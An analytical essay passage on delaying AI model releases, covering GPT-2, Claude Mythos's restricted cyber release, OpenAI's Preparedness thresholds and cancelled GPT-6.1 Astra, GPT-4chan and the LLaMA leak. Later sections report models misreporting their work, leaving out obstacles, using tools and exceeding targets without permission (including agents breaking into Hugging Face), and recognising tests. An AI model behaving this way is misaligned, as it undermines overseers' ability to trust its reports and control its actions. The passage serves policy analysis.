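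The formula assumes that a *false alarm*, a delay for a model that turns out to be harmless, does not weaken the habit. But a false alarm may make people less willing to delay the next time. Suppose that a norm initially adds 10 percentage points to the chance of restraint, and that the loss avoided is still 1,000 units. If false alarms did no damage to the norm, the field could accept up to 100 of them. If each one removed a tenth of the norm's remaining benefit, the field could accept only 16.

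Some critics think AI companies have already lost their credibility. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) argues that the industry advertises its products by exaggerating their dangers. He thinks this has made people suspicious, and that they may conclude the warnings are meant to hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. Jones is writing about predictions of human extinction, which are much bolder than a request for a few months' delay. He supports his argument with a list of failed forecasts and doesn't measure public trust.

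By 2024, Clark thought that every misuse OpenAI had listed for GPT-2 had happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. The effects also seemed less serious than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was producing low-grade content for money, which OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI had imagined what an evil version of itself would do, but there were few such organisations. Abuse became common only when simple interfaces let unskilled people use the technology. After offering its later models through an interface for two years, OpenAI also reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

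This record makes it harder to justify a delay by forecasting specific harms. It does less damage to the precedent argument, which already assumes that the model may be harmless. But that argument still depends on people believing the next warning, and Clark thinks OpenAI made this harder than necessary. OpenAI had compared machine-written news with real news but had done no experiment to support its fear of online impersonation, and Clark concluded that strong claims need strong evidence.

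Clark also suspects that the delay encouraged people to build and publish models like GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. He names Salesforce's CTRL, Grover and the Brown students' copy, and thinks there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published the model. He is probably right, and Leahy did find the air of danger exciting. But far fewer people would have needed a copy if they could have downloaded the original, so the number of replications is a poor measure of how many people would have had such a model. Grover is also an odd example of defiance, because its team withheld the largest version partly on OpenAI's reasoning. The main threat to the precedent argument is resentment that lasts until the next request for a delay, and Clark offers no direct evidence of that.

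OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, connects the GPT-2 delay with the company's earlier belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. If it did, the company could prepare only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects gradual progress and prefers to deploy each system, learn how people misuse it and apply the lessons to the next.

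Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and objected to this history. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reported his reply that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, an approach he considered entirely consistent with its current one. He feared that the company was now setting a burden of proof that would let it keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

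The 2019 record mostly supports Brundage, since people can worry about spam or fake news without expecting a leap to human-level AI. But OpenAI also wanted practice, since it completed its staged release as a test case for the field.

The precedent argument depends partly on whether AI progress is gradual or comes in leaps. If it is gradual, mildly dangerous models will come before very dangerous ones, and researchers can practise delaying the milder ones, which also prevents some harm. If it comes in leaps, they may have only harmless models to practise on. So OpenAI's current view that progress is gradual weakens the case for delaying something like GPT-2. It gives much less support to publishing weights as a way to learn, because a developer can't recall them after discovering a problem.

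In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners, and journalists were immediately reminded of GPT-2. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public in the seven years between the two models. According to The Decoder, the two cases differed in evidence, because Anthropic could point to thousands of serious software flaws that Mythos had found. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create buzz, but he expected the caution was justified this time.

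Specialists still disagreed about Mythos. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues considered it more or less what they had expected. Yet German banks were consulting the authorities about it within two weeks, and the Bank of England said that testing for AI risks had intensified. GPT-2's reputation as a false alarm did not stop these institutions from taking the warning seriously. But one famous false alarm in seven years is far fewer than sixteen, and Mythos came with better evidence, so we can't tell from this case how people would respond to a long series of poorly supported delays.

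Developers can also reduce the damage from delaying a harmless model by describing the delay as a check. An airline that inspects an engine and finds nothing wrong has not raised a false alarm, because everyone expects inspections. Leahy wanted delays for evaluation to become similarly ordinary. Ordinary delays would be numerous, so each would have to be short and cause little disruption for the benefits to outweigh the total burden.

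### Delays that protect a product

A company that sells access to a model would benefit from a norm against publishing copies of it. If EleutherAI's founders had felt obliged to wait until OpenAI was ready to publish GPT-3, they might have protected OpenAI's business for years. Crootof calls this the pretext problem: an organisation can exaggerate a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity, so little deters them from exaggerating.

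Commercial motives can also favour release. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the company's board that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, preferably before a rival did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Willison, 2026). By early 2025 Altman was saying publicly that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (Willison, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a company is acting for the public by whether it publishes.

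They can, however, examine its reasons. Crootof's answer to the pretext problem is that a developer can disclose what a model does and why it is withholding the weights, so that others can compare the safety concern with the commercial benefit. If the reasons are laughable, colleagues can criticise them publicly, which also makes the norm clearer. This works only if somebody outside the company can check the claims. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos before the public could use it, and according to Scientific American its results suggested a real danger, though a more limited one than Anthropic had implied. In February 2019, by contrast, language researchers mostly had to judge GPT-2 from OpenAI's samples.

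Zhang's proposal that OpenAI commit to a release date would also have helped, because a pretext for withholding a model is less useful to a company if it expires. A replicator has much better reason to respect a six-month delay with published tests than an indefinite delay by a company that is selling the same model.

Another approach is to follow a rule that outsiders can check without judging anyone's motives. In 2019 the start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because, as Crootof reports, public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were already that size. Anyone can check a parameter count, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do, as Leahy found when his full-size copy of GPT-2 performed worse than the smallest original version.

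### Whether the habit survives higher stakes

Researchers who practise restraint on harmless models give up little by doing so. A dangerous model will probably also be valuable, because an AI system that can do great damage can usually do a lot of profitable work. The gain from releasing alone may then be large enough to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, where each researcher does better by releasing even if they fully trust the others to withhold. Zelikman supported OpenAI's decision, but he wrote in The Gradient that the field can't fully regulate itself, because if something is profitable and legal, some organisation will eventually do it.

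Waiting also reveals little about a laboratory that loses little by it. Suppose laboratory A thinks there is a 40% chance that laboratory B is principled. A principled laboratory waits 90% of the time, however much it loses by waiting. An opportunistic one waits 70% of the time when it loses little, but only 20% when it loses a lot. Before seeing how B behaves, A puts the chance that B will wait with a dangerous model at 48%, just too low for A to wait in the original game. The table shows how A's estimate changes after it sees B respect one delay.

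| What A has seen | Chance that B is principled | Chance that B waits with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 48% |
| B respected a cheap delay | 46% | 52% |
| B respected an expensive delay | 75% | 73% |

The delay with the smaller sacrifice is just enough to change A's decision, so practice on harmless models can matter when the laboratories are close to the threshold. If a prize of 0.5 has raised the threshold to 67%, only the delay with the larger sacrifice is enough. By this reasoning, the field would learn more from a few cases in which somebody gave up something valuable than from twenty in which nobody lost much.

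Leahy's record fits this worry. He withheld a copy that barely worked, then helped release much better models two years later. His substitute argument may have justified the change, but other laboratories get little assurance from a researcher who defers only until he finds a good enough argument not to.

Askell and colleagues suggest why other industries do better under pressure. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulation, liability and their customers have made it expensive for them to neglect safety. Such measures reduce what a company gains by releasing alone, and can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which trust matters. They also point out that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. A company that expects no next round has little reason to protect its reputation for restraint, so its past delays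 would be a poor guide to what it will do.

Delaying a model that is probably harmless can be useful practice even if it creates only a weak habit of delay. OpenAI gained two things from the GPT-2 delay: a model-sharing agreement that other organisations could adapt, and a clearer idea of which contacts it lacked. A laboratory with a dangerous model would need such an agreement and those contacts within days.

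Anthropic's restriction of Mythos only partly tests the precedent argument, because Anthropic was withholding its own product. The argument is about others who could publish an equivalent model and must decide whether to respect the delay. The groups that kept their copies of GPT-2 private in 2019 are more informative about that decision, but most of them probably considered the model harmless, so they gave up little by waiting.

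## What researchers do with the time a delay gives them

The groups that kept their copies of GPT-2 private in 2019 gave OpenAI time, and the benefit depended partly on how OpenAI used it. To learn from a delay, a developer has to name the harm it fears and choose a test that could show how likely that harm is. Outsiders should run the test, because they have less reason to want a particular answer. The developer should also say beforehand which result would end the delay, since otherwise it can use almost any result to justify what it already wanted to do.

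In February 2019, OpenAI described the harms it feared from GPT-2, and it then found outside researchers to investigate them. Solaiman and colleagues describe partnerships with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could use the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. OpenAI's November report included results from Cornell and Middlebury, but the other two projects were still under way.

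The partners signed a legal agreement that took a lot of negotiation. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This veto was fairly narrow, but a finding that GPT-2's text is easy to disguise could be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing for OpenAI.

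More partners can run more tests, but each partner might leak the model. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four partners and 39% with fifty. OpenAI gave some partners only a secure interface for generating text, which reduces this risk but limits what they can study.

### Whether readers believed the articles

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a false news story and leaves the rest to GPT-2. *Not Your Father’s Bots*, Majalla's reprint of their Foreign Affairs article, describes their test of this scenario. They took a real New York Times report on a captured North Korean cargo ship, had GPT-2 write 20 continuations of its first two paragraphs, and picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 people then read the real opening, followed by either one of these three continuations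 or the rest of the real article.

Of the people who read the most successful continuation, 72% found it credible, compared with 83% for the real article and 58% for the least successful continuation. Readers were about as willing to share the synthetic articles on social media as the real one.

The 72% figure is the highest result among three texts picked as the best of 20, and every reader first read two genuine paragraphs from the Times. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 125 readers, and the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. The study shows that a person working with GPT-2 could produce a believable article, but it doesn't measure how believable the model's text was without that help.

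Kreps and McCain used the version of GPT-2 that was already public, so this result did not depend on the delay. In the August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

A follow-up study did need the withheld model. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text, so nobody hand-picked the best stories. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

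Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought a machine was the author.

OpenAI said in November that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. The difference was not statistically significant, but a survey this small could easily miss a real one. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, Kreps and McCain would have needed about 1,700 readers per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19. They expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and the full model's best stories scored higher than the best from the 774-million-parameter version.

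The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, was most relevant to the decision to publish the 774-million version, but OpenAI published that version in August and Cornell didn't report the increase until October. An earlier comparison of hand-picked texts had also found an increase, with about 66% of readers finding the 355-million model's articles credible and about 75% for the two larger versions.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later found, in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, that reading the synthetic articles did little to change people's views on foreign policy. This result is more important because propagandists usually want to affect what people think or do, and readers can find an article credible without changing their opinions. The researchers first posted the paper in February 2020, more than three months after OpenAI had released the full model.

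This finding would have supported release, though not conclusively. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's propagandists in 2016 were trying to entrench Americans' existing views. Others may want to produce so much noise that people stop listening. An experiment that measures changes of opinion can't rule out either harm, so a developer that fears "disinformation" has to say which effect it means before anyone can choose the right test.

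### Whether anyone could detect the text

If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, they could remove it, and publishing the model would matter less. OpenAI thought a detector would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. Its best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model, when half the test passages were machine-written.

On a real website, far fewer than half the posts may be machine-written. The table is for a hypothetical site with a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector that is equally accurate on human and machine-written posts.

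| Detector's accuracy | Machine posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts that are really machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

A website that deleted everything flagged by the 95% detector would mostly be deleting what people had written.

Solaiman and colleagues also found ways to evade detection. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, a simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76%. A detector trained on text generated with one method of choosing words could do no better than guessing on text generated with another, although training on a mixture of methods helped. Accuracy exceeded 90% only for texts of about 70 words or more. Many online comments are shorter than that, so the tests did little to address Zelikman's fear of faked popular support.

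The detection work weakened one argument for release. Grover's developers and the Brown students had said that large text generators were the best tools for recognising machine-written text. But OpenAI built its best detector on RoBERTa, a smaller model that does not generate text, and it outperformed detectors built on GPT-2 models of similar size. Researchers had to train it on samples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI could publish those without the weights, and had published them in May. Outsiders would still need the weights to study how fine-tuning helps a spammer avoid detection.

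OpenAI was somewhat reassured that websites don't rely on text alone to detect spam. They also look at how quickly an account posts, which other accounts share its internet address and who it is connected to. These signals can expose a spam campaign however well it is written.

### Extremist text and the search for misuse

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings. They generated about 50 passages from each copy, compared the vocabulary with that of the source material, and used a program to sort the passages by topic. Each copy's passages mostly used its own ideology's vocabulary, but occasionally supported the opposing side when the sources had quoted an opponent at length.

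This showed that someone with extremist texts could make a specialised propaganda generator, but not that the output would recruit anybody or work better than the manifestos extremists already circulate. The researchers planned to survey experts and ordinary readers, but had not done so by the time OpenAI released the full model.

Researchers found a use for a poor detector. Grover's detector missed most of the fine-tuned text but almost never flagged human writing as fake. Suppose it wrongly flags one human post in 1,000 and correctly flags 2% of machine-written ones. If it flags 20 of the 1,000 posts published by a network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to suspect a language model, even though most of the posts pass as human.

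OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse but no working code. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed much of that interest to press coverage of its announcement.

The search could reveal little about skilled criminals or governments, who don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. There were also only 11 weeks between the release of the 774-million-parameter version and that of the full model. If a spammer had started building a tool on the first day, with a constant daily chance of finishing and an average completion time of six months, there would be about a 66% chance that he was still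 working on it after 11 weeks. As Clark later acknowledged, most of the misuse came years afterwards, with better models.

### What ended the GPT-2 delay

OpenAI wrote in August that misuse or a partner's findings might change its release plan, but it didn't say how much misuse or which findings would do so. The evidence it later cited was mixed.

| Result | Public by | Effect on the case for release |
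|---|---|---|
| Readers found hand-picked articles nearly as credible as the Times | August 2019 | Weakened it |
| The full model's stories were only slightly more credible than the next version's | November 2019 | Strengthened it |
| Fine-tuning produced consistent extremist text | November 2019 | Weakened it |
| The best detector was well below the accuracy needed | November 2019 | Could support either side |
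| OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse | November 2019 | Strengthened it, slightly |
| Synthetic articles barely changed policy views | February 2020 | Would have strengthened it, but came too late |

Poor detection makes a text generator more dangerous, but OpenAI also said it was releasing the full model to help people detect its output. Without a rule set in advance, outsiders can't tell which results would have led OpenAI to keep the model private. By November the Brown copy and some larger models were already public, so withholding the model longer would have prevented less harm.

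OpenAI could have announced in August, for example, that it would wait another three months if the full model's stories scored more than half a point above the 774-million-parameter version's. It would presumably still have released the model in November, but people would have known that a higher score would have delayed it. Choosing the half-point limit would also have made OpenAI check whether 200 readers per model were enough.

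OpenAI now writes some thresholds down. Under its Preparedness Framework, as the company explained before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach this level, and the company still released it, with advanced uses such as writing attack code blocked. The threshold therefore determines which safeguards OpenAI needs but does not by itself stop a release.

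### Deadlines in computer security

Security researchers have a more established way of limiting a delay, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits a fixed period before publishing the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's search for software flaws, the convention is 90 days from discovery. If the maker releases a fix sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.

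The fixed period protects users against both haste and indefinite secrecy. A finder who wants credit can't publish before the maker has had time to fix the flaw. A maker may prefer not to spend money on a flaw nobody knows about, but it has more reason to fix one that will become public in three months. If it does nothing, users at least learn that they should disconnect or replace the program. The finder doesn't have to judge whether the maker's reasons for secrecy are sincere, a judgment that makes Crootof's pretext problem so difficult in AI.

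This works because the maker can fix the flaw before the deadline. OpenAI had no equivalent fix to make for GPT-2. A published flaw also becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix, while published weights keep working and nobody can recall them.

Sam Altman gave this reason in July 2025 for postponing OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) described the postponement as indefinite, but OpenAI released the model the following month. A replicator asked to wait in July could not have known that the delay would be so short.

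A developer could still set a deadline if it promised to report its test results on that date rather than release the weights. After publishing the results, it would either release the model or explain which result prevented the release and set another date. The developer could keep extending the delay, but it would have to give a reason each time. A replicator would know how long he was agreeing to wait and could fairly reconsider if the date passed without a report.

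### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it feared attacks on software, which people can repair. It announced the restriction and the repair programme together in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

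Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

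For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company already had that description in April. A developer can use this method to commit to a claim about danger before it is safe to show the evidence.

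Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, on 22 May. By then the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 400 of these in its own systems. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

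Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported how many flaws had reached each stage.

| Stage of work on open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security specialists had checked that rating | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that the flaw was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a high or critical flaw to maintainers | 530 |
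| Maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

About 91% of the Mythos findings that were checked were real flaws, and Mythos had rated the severity correctly in 62% of those checked. If the unchecked findings are similar, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. Some of the 530 reports went out without a human check, at the maintainers' request.

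Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't design repairs in time. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but that average presumably covers only finished repairs, so the rest may take longer. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and the company expected many more repairs soon.

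Businesses repairing their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Those flaws may have been less severe, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of people slowed open-source defenders more than a lack of access to Mythos did. In Commey's formula for a defender-first window, hiring people to check and repair flaws would raise the defenders' rate, but finding more flaws would not.

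Most of the evidence about Glasswing comes from Anthropic and partners it chose. Outsiders can check some of it, since six independent security firms did most of the verification and 65 of the 75 repairs came with public notices. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. But Scientific American reported that the institute's results suggested a more limited danger than Anthropic had implied.

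In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. It said it would shift its help from finding flaws towards repairing them. It wanted to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably block attacks. It had not built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

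In September, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's Mythos on at least one measure. Mythos had led in May on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Anthropic's partners therefore had a head start of roughly five months over the public release of a comparable model. OpenAI blocked that model's most dangerous uses, so its release did not automatically give attackers the same ability, whereas publishing equivalent weights would have.

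In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply. This turned a delay for one model into a lasting system for deciding who may use the most powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. Such a system can protect the public without a release date, but it lets one company keep deciding which defenders get the best tools.

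### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at asking users for permission before going ahead, and sometimes used outside tools that might be unsafe without asking. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

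OpenAI had learned from earlier failures to look for this behaviour. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported that a limited rollout among the company's own staff in July revealed problems that its tests had missed. The company stopped the rollout, turned the incidents into new tests and restored limited access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built another test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

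A model that never fails in testing may still fail in use, and the remaining risk depends on the number of trials. If a model behaves well in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many incidents among millions of users. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that tests on single agents can't always predict how groups of them will behave.

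Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1, but said the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may not fix the cause.

OpenAI published the safety report for the next version, GPT-6.2, seven weeks later. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, so it evidently doesn't require every new model to be at least as honest as the last. It may have judged this fault less serious, but outsiders can't check that without knowing the limit it applied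 to both models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its similar scores weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

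## What happens after someone releases anyway

A developer loses most of the benefit of a delay, whatever its purpose, if somebody else publishes an equivalent model first. Colleagues who wanted to wait have few ways to prevent such a release or respond to it. They can try to persuade the person beforehand, condemn the release publicly, ask the website that hosts the files to restrict access, or refuse the person jobs, funding and computing.

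| Response | While the weights are private | Once anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Can prevent the release | Can at most get the person's help in removing files |
| Public condemnation | Can deter someone who expects it and minds it | Can influence the next person's decision |
| Restriction by the host | Can make a release harder to find and download | Can slow casual users, while copies remain elsewhere |
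| Exclusion | Can stop someone who depends on other people's computing | Can punish, and perhaps deter others |

Leahy was persuaded to withhold his model after he gave 25 days' notice and asked for objections. Critics of two later releases had no such opportunity.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, posted a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, one of the models EleutherAI released in 2021, on 134.5 million posts from a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist and misogynist views. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported that ten bots running the model posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Kilcher didn't tell the board's users about the bots, and some suspected that the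 posts came from a government agent or a team of people. Users eventually noticed a stream of empty posts, which appeared because the model was imitating people who post only a picture, but the bots couldn't attach one.

Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models, and released code for running the model on a server. He did not release the bots' code. In the documentation, he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

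In *Decision to Post*, on GPT-4chan's page, KCramer asked why it had seemed a good idea to let the model post so much unfiltered text. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, replied that no ethics board would approve an experiment that exposed teenagers to such posts without their consent. She wanted researchers to register and describe their project before downloading the weights, as they do for some medical data. Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He told journalists that the project was a prank and that people on that board expected bots and foul language anyway.

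Kilcher was using the substitute argument, and he was right that critics should compare his model with what was already public. But he asked for a documented case of harm within days of the release, and hardly anyone could trace a reader's later behaviour to one anonymous post. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who later signed an open letter against the deployment, gave a better answer in The Gradient (2022). He argued that someone could have built a similar model from GPT-J, but Kilcher had already done that work, so a programmer who knew little about AI could now skip several steps. Kurenkov conceded that writing the bot might still be the hardest part.

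The release had some research value, though less than Kilcher suggested. He pointed out that GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-3 on a standard test of truthfulness. Kurenkov replied that on the multiple-choice questions all these models did worse than random guessing, because the test is designed to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions. A model that has forgotten some misconceptions and guesses more often will score higher. GPT-4chan could also have helped researchers train programs to detect hate speech. For that purpose, Kilcher could have sent the weights to anyone who emailed him with a good reason, and he was already asking researchers to contact him for the record of the bots' conversations.

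Hugging Face initially left the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in KCramer's discussion that the company had decided this after a lot of internal debate, provided the documentation carried clear warnings and visitors couldn't try the model on the page. Four days after the video, the company added a hastily built "gate" that limited who could download the files, and soon disabled access altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. When one user complained that he couldn't get through the gate, another directed him to a complete copy elsewhere.

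Persuasion might have worked earlier. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he published the weights. The gate was not ready then, and Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, later said the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait for it. Kilcher could have accepted a short delay without agreeing with his critics, and the request would have come from a company he had approached himself. But he had not asked Hugging Face about the bots, and Delangue said the company would probably have tried to discourage that experiment.

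### The open letter and its critics

On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement for other researchers to sign. They called the deployment of GPT-4chan "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and wrote that Kilcher's actions deserved censure (Liang and Reich, 2022). By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Miles Brundage.

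The bots had stopped and Hugging Face had already disabled the download, so the letter could only affect what other people did later, and its guidance for them was fairly narrow. Liang and Reich objected to the undisclosed bots but granted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech to study it. They did not say whether Kilcher should have published the weights. They also wrote that the field lacked norms for developing and deploying such models, so it is unclear what rule they thought he had broken. They had a firmer basis for criticising the bots, because researchers have long accepted that they need consent to experiment on people.

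Some researchers who disliked the project also objected to the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who opposed the unrestricted deployment but thought that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Tran had a point about the choice of target, since many signatories worked for large AI companies and could censure a YouTuber much more safely than their own employer.

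Condemnation can also reward the person it is aimed at. Kilcher's video soon had 143,000 views and became the fifth most popular on his channel, although he earned no advertising income from it. Kurenkov concluded from messages in Kilcher's public chat group that Kilcher had to some extent expected the outrage. Oakden-Rayner received a wave of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. The prospect of an angry letter may make a release more appealing to someone who wants attention. Other people may have dropped similar plans after reading the letter, but nobody can tell how many did.

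There is little sign that anyone excluded Kilcher from the field. Kilcher's Hugging Face profile still lists other models, a research paper from April 2023 and membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. Permanent exclusion would have been a harsh penalty for a case with no documented victim. It could also have led the next prankster to publish anonymously, leaving critics with nobody to talk to.

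### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Applicants needed Meta's approval and had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on many tests, and it ran on a single chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted the models on 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central host could delete them.

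Meta had effectively given every researcher it approved the power to publish the model. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Meta refused to answer questions about where the leak came from. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said only that some people had tried to get around the approval process. She had signed the letter against Kilcher the year before.

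Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had helped start EleutherAI, made the leaked models much easier to get. He described this in an interview with The Verge, which he published under his username, shawwn (2023). The BitTorrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, but the files he had already received included the leaker's own link to Meta's server, which was far faster. He told people about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It took Presser 90 minutes to put a full copy on a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the models.

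Presser could regard his contribution as small because the weights were already public, but he had replaced a slow download with a quick one, which matters most to people with little patience or skill. He also worked out that many early users thought LLaMA was bad because Meta's sample code had poor settings. With better settings, he found the model close to GPT-3. He expected the benefits of such technology to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, though he could imagine scammers using it to call elderly people all day. Nobody had time to dispute this estimate with him before he acted.

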